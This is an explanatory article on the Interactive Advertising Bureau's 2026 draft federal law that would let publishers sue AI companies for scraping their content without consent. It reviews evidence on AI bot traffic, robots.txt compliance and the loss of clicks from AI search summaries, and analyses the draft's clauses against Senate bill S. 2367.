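# The IAB's proposed federal law to make AI companies pay publishers

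## What did the IAB propose in February 2026?

The AI Accountability for Publishers Act is a draft federal law that the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association for the US online advertising industry, released on 2 February 2026. It would let publishers sue companies that automatically collect their web pages and use them without permission to train AI systems or write summaries. The IAB wrote the text as a model for Congress, and it has not been introduced as a bill. *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* (Guaglione, 2026) reported that the more than 300 publishing executives who went to Washington in late September 2026 to lobby against scraping supported a different measure, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act.

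David Cohen, the IAB's president and chief executive, announced the draft in his keynote at the group's Annual Leadership Meeting in Palm Desert, California. "Free riding isn't just unfair. It's stealing," he told several hundred advertising executives, according to Axios' *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping*. The statement that the IAB (2026) issued the same day ends with "you take my content, you pay for it." Cohen argued that publishers spend money on articles and let people read them for free in return for seeing ads, while AI companies take the articles, build products with them and keep the proceeds. In his view, AI companies have gained at the publishers' expense, so they owe the publishers money.

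Anthony Katsur, who runs IAB Tech Lab, the IAB affiliate that writes technical standards for the industry, had used this language months earlier. He told a conference of publishers in Nashville that crawling a site without paying is "theft, full stop", according to AdExchanger's *The IAB Tech Lab Isn't Pulling Any Punches*. At that point the lobbying aimed to get lawmakers to prioritize copyright enforcement, but the February draft takes a different legal approach.

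### Whom the IAB represents

The IAB began in 1996 as a publishers' group and now has more than 700 members, including media companies, brands, advertising agencies and technology firms. The IAB's *Annual Report 2025* lists the New York Times Company, News Corporation, Hearst, Condé Nast, Google, Meta, Microsoft Advertising and Amazon Ads as members, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sat on the 2025 board of IAB Tech Lab, and an Amazon executive chaired it. Members' dues made up about $21.8 million of the IAB's projected $38.3 million in revenue for 2025.

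The proposal would expose some of the IAB's own dues-paying members to lawsuits. In an interview after the speech, Cohen said he had not taken it to the membership beforehand but had the approval of the chair and vice chair (AdExchanger, *IAB CEO David Cohen*, 2026). He said he would be "really shocked" if it surprised anyone, since the IAB had been talking to some of its big members for about two years about what AI was doing to publishers.

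The announcement also came at an awkward time for him, after complaints that the IAB was neglecting publishers. PPC Land's *Ad tech veteran slams IAB's 2026 agenda for abandoning publishers* (2026) reports that on 15 January Andy Batkin, who describes himself as a founding member of the IAB, complained on LinkedIn that the meeting's agenda had no session on helping publishers earn new revenue. He wrote that an organisation created "to JUST serve publishers" was ignoring a threat to their existence. Batkin has a commercial interest in the issue, because his company, Duration Media, makes advertising technology for publishers. The agenda did include a workshop on publishing and AI, though it dealt mainly with protecting traffic. AdExchanger's *The IAB Tech Lab Publisher Protocol for 2026* (2026) also describes an "uproar" among publishers and their technology suppliers in the weeks before the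 meeting.

Cohen rejected the charge. He told AdExchanger that the health of publishers "is critical to the health of our overall business", because without publishers advertisers have no content to appear beside. The draft makes that answer somewhat more credible. In 2022, when senators proposed to bar digital advertising companies from supplying technology for both buying and selling ads, Cohen objected that the bill was "intended to punish a few companies" (IAB, 2022). Four years later, in a real change of position, he was asking Congress for a law under which Google, an IAB member, could be a defendant. But this change does little to address Batkin's complaint, which was about money publishers could earn in the first quarter of 2026.

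### How a site earns money, and what bots do to it

A free, ad-funded site earns money when advertisers pay for ads shown or clicked, so its income depends on the number of human visits. In a hypothetical case where advertisers pay $5 per thousand ads shown and each page carries three, a million page views earn $15,000. If views fall to 600,000, the same articles earn $9,000 but cost just as much to write. US online advertising brought in $259 billion in 2024 by the IAB's count, but most of that doesn't go to publishers. PPC Land cites IAB Tech Lab research that found the ten largest technology companies have an 80.8% share.

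A bot, also known as a crawler or scraper, is software that fetches web pages automatically. Advertisers pay to reach people, so a bot's visit earns the publisher nothing directly. The publisher may still benefit later, depending on what the bot's operator does with the copy.

The oldest is search indexing. A search engine fetches pages so that it can list them, and people who find a page in the list click through to it. Publishers let these bots in for decades because, as Cloudflare explains, search crawlers made sites easier to find and so brought in visitors and ad revenue. (Cloudflare runs network services for a large part of the web and sells tools for controlling bots, so it has a commercial interest in this subject.)

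The second use is training, in which a developer gathers large amounts of text and adjusts an AI model on it until the model can produce new text. An article may help shape the model, but someone who later uses the model has no particular reason to visit the site where the article appeared.

In the third case, an AI system summarizes one or more web pages, often within seconds of a user's question. The summary may include links, but a reader who wanted to know when a law takes effect can get the date from it without visiting the publisher's page. The publisher then shows that reader no ads, even though it supplied the information.

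Only search indexing reliably sends readers back. *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker's account of Cloudflare's new controls, calls search the behaviour that "most naturally funnels back visitors". Site owners seem to agree. About 17% of sites on Cloudflare use some mechanism to block AI training, while fewer than 1% block search bots altogether (Rijo, 2026, *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*). But sites get less from search than they used to. Lee and Becker point out that Google now answers many questions directly on the results page, and some companies use a single bot for both search and AI. The IAB's draft defines "bot" broadly enough to cover search crawlers, and ties liability largely to what is done with content after a bot fetches it.

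Publishers usually distinguish between these uses with robots.txt, a public file that lists which pages of a website bots may fetch. A publisher can write one rule for a named search crawler and another for a named training crawler. Newer additions to the format let publishers state a preference for each purpose, such as allowing search but not training. By September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains were using a Cloudflare service that tells bots in the file not to use the site for training (Cloudflare, 2025).

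Robots.txt is only a notice. A bot's operator can ignore it, or give the bot a false name so that the rule seems not to apply. Rijo quotes Cloudflare as saying that the file "cannot identify who is crawling." A publisher that wants to keep bots out has to block them by technical means, which is hard when a bot passes for an ordinary reader. The IAB proposes legal consequences for ignoring the notice.

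### Fair use and unjust enrichment

Copyright law generally requires permission to copy someone's work, but the fair use exception in section 107 of the US Copyright Act allows some copying without it. MediaPost's *IAB Unveils Draft Bill Aimed At AI Scraping* gives the examples of a reviewer who quotes from a book and a project that scans books so that people can search them. AI companies rely on the same exception when copyright owners sue them, arguing that training a model uses the works to make something new.

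Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone has gained at another's expense and must, in fairness, give the gain back. It comes from judge-made law and is far older than copyright; Cohen traces it to the Romans. In the standard example, a bank pays money into the wrong account, and the account holder has done nothing wrong but still cannot keep it. The accusation is therefore milder than the "stealing" in Cohen's speech. The claim also has a tactical appeal for the IAB, because it has no fair use defence, according to Michael Hahn, the group's general counsel, in Digiday's *WTF is the IAB’s AI Accountability for Publishers Act*.

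### Cohen's case for acting now

Cohen called the scraping of publishers' content an "existential crisis". He argued in the IAB statement that if AI companies can keep taking content for free, few ad-supported publishers of any kind will remain within a few years. A handful of premium titles would survive on subscriptions. AI companies would also have less good material to summarise and worse data to train on. Axios reported that he warned on stage of the internet becoming "an echo chamber of recycled, low-quality information".

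"Free riding" likely explains why AI companies would not pay publishers without a law, even if they need those publishers to stay in business. Each company benefits just as much from publishers' survival if only its competitors pay, while a company that pays alone takes on a cost its rivals avoid. A law that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage. This is probably the best economic argument for legislation, although Cohen left it mostly implicit.

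Cohen sees online publishers in a similar position to local newspapers in the mid-2000s, when advertising revenue moved to technology platforms, thousands of local outlets closed, and many places became "news deserts" with no local reporting. The comparison works as a warning about how quickly an industry can decline and how hard it is to rebuild a newsroom, but it is a weaker argument for this particular law. By Cohen's own account, local papers declined because advertisers moved their money, so a right to sue over copying would not have saved them. Some of the platforms that gained from that shift are now IAB members.

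Not everyone at the meeting shared his alarm. On a panel the day before the keynote, Lisa Ryan Howard, the global chief revenue officer of Hearst Magazines, compared AI to the arrival of social media. She called the change "manageable" for publishers that focus on their audiences and find other income, such as events and commerce, Axios reported. Hearst is a large company with many titles, so her confidence may not apply to a small site that relies on ads alone. Cohen's "few years" is a forecast, and his written statement contains no figures for lost traffic or revenue.

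Hahn told Digiday that Congress should not wait to legislate until a "full-on crisis exists". Taken literally, this contradicts his chief executive, Cohen, who had already declared a crisis. The two statements are consistent if Cohen meant that the threat is to publishers' existence and Hahn meant that most of the damage is still to come. Hahn's claim is more cautious and easier to defend.

Both men also argued that the courts are too slow. Publishers with enough money can sue under existing copyright law, but Cohen expects years of litigation and disagreement among judges before the Supreme Court settles the matter. Hahn spoke of five years. Judges have already disagreed. In 2025, as MediaPost recounts, two judges of the same federal court in California decided cases about training on books. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use and "exceedingly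 transformative". Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, Meta, but said that such copying would likely be illegal in most cases.

The same set of cases is partial evidence against Cohen's argument. Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of pirated books, and the company later agreed to settle those claims, so a lawsuit can produce money well before the Supreme Court rules. But pirated books are very different from articles that a publisher has put on the open web, so the settlement gives news sites little reassurance.

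### A right to sue, with no set price

Many people misunderstood the draft when it was announced. The introduction to AdExchanger's interview describes a law that would "mandate" payment for content used in training. The notes to AdExchanger's podcast episode *The Publisher Path Through AI* (2026) describe Cohen as demanding that AI companies be "legally required to pay publishers", and his own slogan is easy to read the same way.

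The IAB's *AI Accountability for Publishers Act* (2026) would give publishers a right to sue in federal court when AI companies use their work without consent. An AI company would need the publisher's permission first, and the publisher could refuse, grant it for free or negotiate a price. The company would owe money if the two sides agreed on a price or if a court found that it had gone ahead without consent. The draft imposes no general duty to pay, sets no fee per article or visit and no schedule of rates, and creates no agency to collect money. It also doesn't create a compulsory licence, which would let anyone use a work without asking as long as they paid a price fixed by law.

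To make a claim, a publisher would have to track bot traffic, show that a particular company's bots had taken its content, and then go to court, Digiday explains. The proposal therefore relies on more litigation, despite the complaint that litigation takes too long. The IAB is counting on deterrence. Hahn described the draft's provision for triple damages as the main "disincentive" to scraping, and if the threat were large enough, companies might buy licences without being sued. If they did not, a small site with no traffic records and no lawyer would collect nothing.

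## Is AI scraping harming publishers as the IAB says?

The IAB argues that AI bots are taking more and more content, that readers are clicking through to publishers less often, and that ad-funded publishers are losing money as a result. Hahn told Digiday that growing bot traffic and shrinking human traffic "will lead to a terrible place for publishers." There is good evidence that bot traffic is growing and clicks are falling. The evidence for lost revenue is much thinner, and most of it concerns AI summaries, with little on training.

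### Bots are taking more pages

Most figures on AI bots come from TollBit and Cloudflare, which both sell tools for controlling bots. TollBit publishes its *State of the Bots* reports on the same website as its "bot & agent paywall", which charges AI companies for access. Both firms can see traffic that outside researchers can't, but they gain customers when publishers worry about bots.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* counted one AI visitor for every 200 visitors to the sites it tracks at the start of 2025, and one for every 50 by the second quarter. By the fourth quarter, there was one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that human visits rose 1% in the third quarter and fell 5% in the fourth, so nearly all of the later increase came from more bot visits. Rijo reports that TollBit counted more than 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026.

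One visit in 31 is still only about 3% of the total. The share is higher in Cloudflare's public data, where AI bots made 6.3% of classified requests in October 2026, up from 5.3% in September, according to the *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) from SEOmator, which sells tools for improving a site's search ranking. Bots that serve both search and AI, such as Google's, made another 4%.

In September 2026, publishers argued in Washington that bots account for more than 60% of internet traffic. This is weak evidence about AI, because 54.6% of requests in SEOmator's breakdown came from bots that had nothing to do with AI. The total also depends heavily on what is counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots* (2026) also used Cloudflare data, but put the share of all bots at about 35%.

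Cloudflare also publishes a "crawl-to-refer ratio", the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each visitor its products send back. SEOmator collected the 2026 figures:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

These ratios are a poor measure of harm because they can change quickly. Anthropic's ratio fell by 99% between January and October. SEOmator attributes the fall to Anthropic's Claude chatbot starting to send readers to the pages it cites. The ratio for Perplexity, an AI search company, rose because its crawling grew much faster than the visits it sent to publishers.

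The count of visitors is also incomplete. Cloudflare recognises a referral by a label that the browser passes on. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* warns that visits from Claude's app carry no such label, so the ratios may be too high by an unknown amount. Anthropic told reporters that it could not confirm Cloudflare's numbers (Dataconomy, 2025). Missing labels also distort OpenAI's October figure. On SEOmator's site, visits from ChatGPT rose 48% that month, while the share carrying the label fell from about half to almost none.

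Even a perfect count would combine training bots with search bots. Training bots can't send readers to publishers, as PPC Land points out, so a company that trains heavily will have a high ratio of crawls to referrals even if its search product sends many readers.

### The scraping trade and robots.txt

Some AI companies can have other services collect web pages for them. TollBit has documented nearly 40 services that do this for AI developers and other businesses, often working around paywalls. When a customer requests a page, the service fetches it, and the publisher's records don't include the customer's name and often contain no sign of a bot. Published counts of AI bots therefore probably miss a lot of scraping.

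Digiday wrote that all of these services flout robots.txt, but TollBit (2026) later said only that "many" do not comply by default. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, argues that publishers are at a structural disadvantage because cost and delay limit most sites to one security provider, while an AI company can switch between dozens of scraping tools. In AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*, Amelia Binder, who runs government affairs at the publisher Axel Springer, said that most stealth bots on its sites take content so that their operators can pass it off as their own or resell it. A publisher that wants to sue would first have to find out who bought the copy.

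Bots that do identify themselves often ignore robots.txt too. TollBit found that AI bots ignored it in 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025 and 30% in the fourth. ChatGPT-User, which opens a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, had the worst record, with 42% of its fetches in the fourth quarter coming from sites that had explicitly blocked it.

TollBit reported that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of AI page-fetching bots on European sites reached pages that the sites had closed to them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. The earlier 30% figure covered requests from all kinds of AI bots, so the lower figure isn't evidence that compliance has improved. A bot can also have no recorded violations simply because few sites name it in robots.txt. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, Anthropic's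 equivalent of ChatGPT-User.

Part of the disagreement is over what robots.txt is for. OpenAI's documentation says the file may not apply to its ChatGPT-User bot, because a person asked for the page. Perplexity says the same of its own page-fetching bot, while Anthropic says all its bots obey the file. TollBit counts every request to a page that robots.txt closes to bots as a violation, whatever the operator's policy. OpenAI has a point, since nobody expects a person with a browser to read robots.txt first. But that person would have seen the publisher's ads, and nobody sees them when ChatGPT-User fetches the page.

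Academic measurements are more favourable to the large developers' training bots. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested whether individual bots obeyed rules that limited their speed, limited which parts of a site they could visit, or banned them. It scored each from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which both gather training data, scored 1 on the ban. PerplexityBot scored 0.20. Apple's bot scored 0.04, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt, and ByteDance's scored 0.03.

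Some of those scores may rest on very few visits, since a bot needed only five under each rule to be included. ChatGPT-User also scored 1 on the ban, which is hard to reconcile with TollBit's 42% later that year. Its behaviour may have changed. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt. The measurements suggest that publishers can keep out the best-known training bots with robots.txt, but have much less control over bots that fetch pages for answers and over scrapers that hide.

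### Readers click less when they see a summary

A bot's visit does not by itself make a publisher lose a reader. Researchers have to compare similar searches with and without AI summaries to show that the summaries reduce readership. Nearly all of this research concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing above its ordinary search results in the United States in May 2024.

The most widely quoted figures come from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing altogether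 after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Google shows summaries for some kinds of searches more than others, which could explain the gap. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may never have intended to visit a website. The Pew researchers adjusted for the wording of each search and for each person's habits, and the gap remained, but they make no causal claim. They also recreated the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the original searches, so they may have put some searches in the wrong group.

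An experiment avoids the first problem. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of participants in the groups with and without summaries noticed no change or were unsure.

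On searches where Google produced a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Summaries therefore cut clicks by about 38% and raised the share of searches with no outside click from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike when Google produced no summary, as one would expect if the summaries caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised the drop in clicks to 39.8%.

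That is somewhat smaller than the gap in Pew's data, where clicks were almost halved. The objection is probably right that some of Pew's gap reflects the kind of search, but most of it seems to be real.

Google has argued that summaries help publishers by sending them more interested visitors. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this in how long people stayed on a site or how quickly they left. People also didn't search more often, which could have made up for fewer clicks per search. The drop in clicks came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, and those lower down made no difference.

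The 38% applies only to searches with a summary, which were 42% of the total in this experiment. Across all searches, these figures imply that publishers lost roughly 15% of their clicks from Google. The participants were paid volunteers who used Chrome on a desktop, so the result could be different on phones.

How often Google's AI summaries affect a publisher depends on what it writes about. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and much lower for politically sensitive topics. A site that explains how to remove stains is therefore more exposed than one that covers Congress.

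A much larger study, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions during 2024, when Google had introduced summaries in the United States but not in most of Europe. Visits from search engines to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or some 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the paper estimated a drop of about 15%, and that outdated figure is still cited, including in Xu and colleagues' paper.

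Five per cent probably understates the effect on exposed readers, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all of the loss came from there, American search visits fell by roughly 12% to 14%, close to the overall loss in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. But this method is weaker than an experiment, because anything else that affected only English-language readers in 2024 would also affect the result.

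Some sites gain from Google's AI summaries. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared 70,683 Reddit communities that the summaries could draw on with 34,329 adult-content communities that the summaries excluded. After the summaries arrived, average daily comments rose from 105 to 115 in the first group and fell from 32 to 29 in the second. Reddit is unusual, though, because the summaries cite it very often and it has a data-sharing agreement with Google that most publishers lack. AdExchanger reports that Reddit still planned to test requiring readers to log in, partly to keep AI from scraping its content.

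Chatbots and AI search tools do not make up for the lost clicks. TollBit found that the share of their answers that led to a click on a publisher's link fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. Sites with licensing deals had higher rates, but theirs also fell, from 8.8% in the first quarter to 1.33% in the fourth. On average, Google sent publishers 678 visitors for every one from an AI application.

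### What this costs publishers

A publisher loses money from a lost click if the page carries ads. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least half of the pages that Google's summaries cited. Google kept showing its own ads on the results pages with summaries, and Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries did not reduce clicks on those ads. These findings are the strongest support for the IAB's complaint that someone else profits from publishers' work, at least in Google's case.

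If half of the hypothetical site's million page views begin with a Google search, losing 15% of its search visits would reduce its views by 75,000 and its $15,000 income by $1,125, or 7.5%. Many sites could survive that, but a site that gets nearly all its readers from Google and answers mostly practical questions could lose several times as much.

Reports from the industry fit this uneven pattern. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association for premium publishers, in which the typical member got 10% fewer visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. Twice as many members reported a decline as reported a gain. In the worst cases, the music site Stereogum blamed AI summaries for the loss of 70% of its ad revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell by 90%.

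In the first four months of 2026, as many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a click to a website, according to data from the research firm SparkToro cited by UCLA Anderson Review. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic."

However, a company's explanation for its own troubles is weak evidence, and AI summaries cannot account for all of these losses. Business Insider, which cut 21% of its staff, saw its search traffic fall 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but about two-thirds of that period had passed before Google introduced AI summaries nationwide.

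Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found other reasons for caution. Total visits to the newspapers they studied had already dropped in early 2023. Before May 2024, the decline was in direct visits, where people go straight to a site, while visits from search held steady. Search visits fell only after Google had both introduced summaries and, in August 2024, changed how it ranks pages. Direct visits also kept falling, and search summaries are unlikely to explain that because those readers don't arrive through search.

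Publishers also pay to serve the bots. Binder told AdExchanger that managing bots accounts for 25% of Politico's hosting costs, which the company "didn't budget for." Conan Gallaty, who runs the Tampa Bay Times, said bot traffic "taxes our ability to serve customers", and some publishers report that readers have had trouble opening articles. DataDome, another seller of bot controls, counted 9 billion requests from Meta's AI bots in the second quarter of 2026, and those bots sent back no readers, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*.

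The Politico figure is a quarter of the hosting bill, but Binder did not say how large that bill is. Hosting usually costs a newsroom far less than salaries. The figure also comes from a company that was lobbying for a law against stealth bots. Still, publishers bear this cost even when they lose no readers, and a small site with little technical help may find it harder to absorb.

Some publishers expect to cope, and Howard of Hearst Magazines called the change "manageable". Hiring data partly support that view. Zhao and Berman found no cut in newsroom hiring relative to other jobs after ChatGPT appeared, and the share of job postings for editorial work rose. But hiring is a slow and indirect sign of financial health, and their main analysis stops before AI summaries arrived.

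No study links AI summaries to publishers' finances. The experiment and the Wikipedia study measured visits, not income, and Wikipedia carries no ads. Fewer visits very likely mean less ad income, but the size of the loss also depends on ad prices and on how many pages each visitor reads.

### Training does a different kind of harm

The IAB draft covers training as well as summaries, but the studies of Google's AI Overviews cover only summaries. A publisher cannot use those studies to show that training reduced its readership.

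A chatbot can replace some visits to websites using only what it learned in training. ChatGPT could not search the web when it launched in November 2022. Lyu and colleagues (2025), cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that after the launch, Wikipedia articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than articles that did not. Other researchers found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another.

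Both are reference sites, whose content stays useful for years. News is less exposed to this kind of replacement because a model cannot have learned about events that happened after its training ended. It has to fetch a current article, and the harm then comes from summarizing that article. This fits Zhao and Berman's finding that search visits to news publishers held steady for the first 18 months of ChatGPT and fell after summaries arrived.

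Zhao and Berman's most surprising result is that publishers lost traffic after using robots.txt to block AI bots, mostly in 2023. Their weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks, compared with publishers that had not blocked the bots. A separate panel of human readers showed a similar but less certain drop, so lost bot visits probably don't explain the whole decline. Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is that chatbots stopped mentioning the publishers by name.

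This weakens the idea that each publisher would regain readers by keeping training bots out, but it doesn't prove training is harmless. A publisher that blocks bots cannot remove its old articles from a finished model, and the chatbot can answer from competing publishers' pages instead.

The more direct loss from training is in licence fees. If AI companies would otherwise have bought a licence, free scraping deprives publishers of that fee even if they lose no readers. The size of the loss depends on what a licence would cost, which can't be determined from traffic figures.

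A growing share of AI scraping is for search and answers, the use for which the evidence of harm is strongest. On Cloudflare's network, fetching for this use rose from 2.6% of AI bot requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in October, while training's share was almost unchanged at 43.8%. Another 39% of requests came from bots with mixed purposes, and nobody outside the AI companies can tell which use those copies served. TollBit saw a similar change on its sites between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, when training crawls fell by around 15% and page fetching for answers rose by about 33%.

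### Will few ad-funded publishers be left?

The measured losses are much smaller than Cohen's forecast would require. A drop of about 15% in clicks from Google is serious, but it would not put most of the industry out of business on its own.

Publishers could lose more traffic if Google shows summaries on more searches. If every search had one and the effect stayed the same, publishers would lose about 40% of their clicks from Google. The hypothetical site would then earn $12,000 instead of $15,000. If it had been making a 10% profit, it would be losing money and would have to cut staff or find other income. A site that got 90% of its views from search would earn $9,600.

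Google's AI Mode, which replaces the list of results with a conversation, could reduce clicks to publishers further. Agarwal and Sen assigned some participants to it, and those who kept using it clicked through to publishers much less than people using ordinary search. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because so many other participants dropped out or found ways around AI Mode. The dropouts also suggest that many people did not want to search this way in early 2026.

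Cohen's forecast is therefore plausible for small sites that answer practical questions, depend on Google and have no other income. It would come true for ad-funded publishing as a whole only if losses were much larger than anyone has yet measured.

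## What does the draft law say?

The draft is short, with five sections that contain a title, nine definitions, a right to sue, some general provisions and a start date. Aaron Rubin, a lawyer at Gunderson Dettmer, told Digiday that the proposal was relatively simple because it comes down to getting consent and honouring robots.txt. That is a fair summary of the aim, but several clauses are hard to apply, partly because the IAB seems to have adapted them from a bill about personal data. The text is still a trade group's proposal, so a sponsor in Congress could fix these clauses before introducing it.

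### The bill the IAB adapted

The earlier bill is the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), or S. 2367. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2025. It would let individuals sue anyone who uses their personal data or copyrighted work without consent, including to train AI. As of January 2026, AGORA's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the bill as proposed.

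The IAB draft doesn't mention S. 2367, but the wording is too similar to be a coincidence. Both use the phrase "appropriate, use, collect, process, sell, or otherwise exploit" and require consent that is "freely given, informed, and unambiguous". Some differences look like slips. For example, S. 2367 applies to conduct "in or affecting" interstate commerce, but the IAB draft omits the "or".

| | S. 2367 | IAB draft |
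|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Individuals | Any person, including a company |
| What it protects | Personal data and copyrighted work | Copyrighted material on public-facing sites and apps |
| Does the claim need a bot? | No | Yes |
| Minimum award | $1,000 | None |
| Courts | Federal or state | Federal |
| State law | Preserved | Displaced where it concerns ownership of intellectual property |
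| Contract terms it voids | Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers | Arbitration clauses |
| Research exemption | None | Non-commercial academic research, on conditions |
| Start | No date set | 180 days after enactment |

The biggest change is who can sue. S. 2367 protects individuals, so it would help a publishing company only indirectly. AdExchanger's *Sorry, LLMs* pointed out that the bill would affect publishers that carry work whose copyright an individual owns. The IAB replaced "individual" with "person" and defined that word to include corporations, partnerships and government bodies.

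Small sites could collect less under the IAB draft than under S. 2367, because the draft sets no minimum award. The hypothetical site earns 1.5 cents per page view, so a hundred lost visits cost it $1.50. Under S. 2367, a blogger who lost that much could still collect $1,000. To collect more than $1.50 under the IAB draft, the blogger would have to prove a larger loss or show that the content was worth more.

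The sentence in the IAB draft that overrides fair use would also displace state laws on the ownership of intellectual property. S. 2367, by contrast, sets a minimum and lets states give people stronger rights.

### What content the draft covers

The most obvious mistake in the adaptation is in the definition of "covered content", the material that a publisher could sue over. The draft defines it as information that "identifies, relates to, describes, is generated by a person and is protected" under federal copyright law. The definition is missing an "or", apparently because the IAB merged two separate entries in S. 2367, one for data that identifies or relates to an individual and one for copyrighted work that an individual generates.

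Read literally, the definition covers only content that identifies and describes a person and is also someone's copyrighted work. Most recipes and product reviews would not qualify. A court would probably read the definition as if it had an "or" between the two requirements, and then any copyrighted material would qualify. The words about identifying and describing people, which are left over from a privacy bill, would then have almost no effect.

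S. 2367 protects copyrighted work whether or not the owner has registered it with the Copyright Office. National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) called this a departure from current law, which requires registration before an owner can sue for infringement. Registration is a burden for a site that publishes dozens of short articles a day. The IAB dropped S. 2367's useful phrase, and its draft does not address registration. Publishers could probably still sue without registering, because the draft's claim is not for infringement, but a defendant could argue otherwise.

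The content must also come from a "digital property", which means a public-facing website, page or app, including a social network or a video player. The draft doesn't specify whether an article behind a paywall is public-facing. The site is public-facing because anyone can visit it, but only subscribers can see the full article. This matters because many of the scraping services that TollBit identified bypass paywalls.

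### Three grounds for liability

Section 3(a) contains the main rule. It applies to anyone who uses a bot to exploit covered content without "express, prior consent", if the visit has one of three results:

- the creation, training, fine-tuning or operation of a generative AI system;
- a summary or other "substitutive output" that such a system makes from the content;
- unauthorised use of the content in breach of the site's terms.

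A company that meets these conditions "shall be unjustly enriched and be liable". The publisher would not have to prove separately that it was unfair for the company to keep what it gained.

The rule is awkward to apply to training, because the bot's visit must "result in" the training or the model. One article makes no noticeable difference to a model trained on billions of pages, so a developer could argue that the model would exist without it. A court would probably reject that argument, since otherwise almost no single publisher could win. Wording such as "contributes to" would have avoided the problem.

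The word "substitutive" suggests that a summary would count only if it replaces a visit to the publisher's site, but the draft doesn't define the word. The limit may not matter, because any answer a chatbot writes from a fetched page arguably involves the "operation" of a generative AI system, which is a ground for liability by itself.

The ground about a site's terms doesn't mention AI. MediaPost described it as a rule for AI companies, but section 3(a) applies to "any person". This raises the question of whether the AI Accountability for Publishers Act would also cover copying that involves no AI. For example, a shop whose terms forbid copying might be able to sue a price-comparison service that used an ordinary bot to copy its product descriptions.

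Whether the comparison service owes anything depends on whether the definition uses "includes" or "means". In S. 2367, the phrase that ends in "otherwise exploit" *includes* AI training and AI output, so it also keeps its ordinary meaning. In the IAB draft, the phrase and its variants *mean* training and output, so they cover only those two uses. If "exploit" in section 3(a) is one of those variants, the comparison service hasn't exploited anything under the draft and doesn't owe anything.

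But if every claim must involve AI training or output, as that reading requires, the ground about a site's terms adds nothing, because the other two already cover everything. Courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless, so the shop would have a serious argument for the broader reading. If it won, any site could use its own terms to create a federal claim against bots that have nothing to do with AI. The definition and the draft's title both support the narrower reading, but the text is not conclusive.

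### Who could be sued, and who could sue

If an AI company hired a scraping service, the publisher could sue both. Section 3(a) covers whoever deploys or controls a bot, and also anyone who "engages or otherwise causes a third party to deploy" one.

This is one of the better parts of the draft, but a publisher would still have to identify the scraping service's customer. A publisher that knew which service had sent the bot could sue the service and demand its records in court. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act is more direct. According to National Law Review, it would let people use an administrative subpoena to make AI developers disclose their training data.

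A company that buys pages someone else has already scraped may fall outside section 3(a), even if it trains a model on every page, because it did not deploy the bot or cause anyone else to. S. 2367 would cover that buyer, because its claim depends on how a company uses the data and does not require a bot. It also covers anyone who aids and abets the use. By tying liability to bots, the IAB made its draft fit the complaint about scraping more closely, but it may have let companies avoid liability by buying scraped pages.

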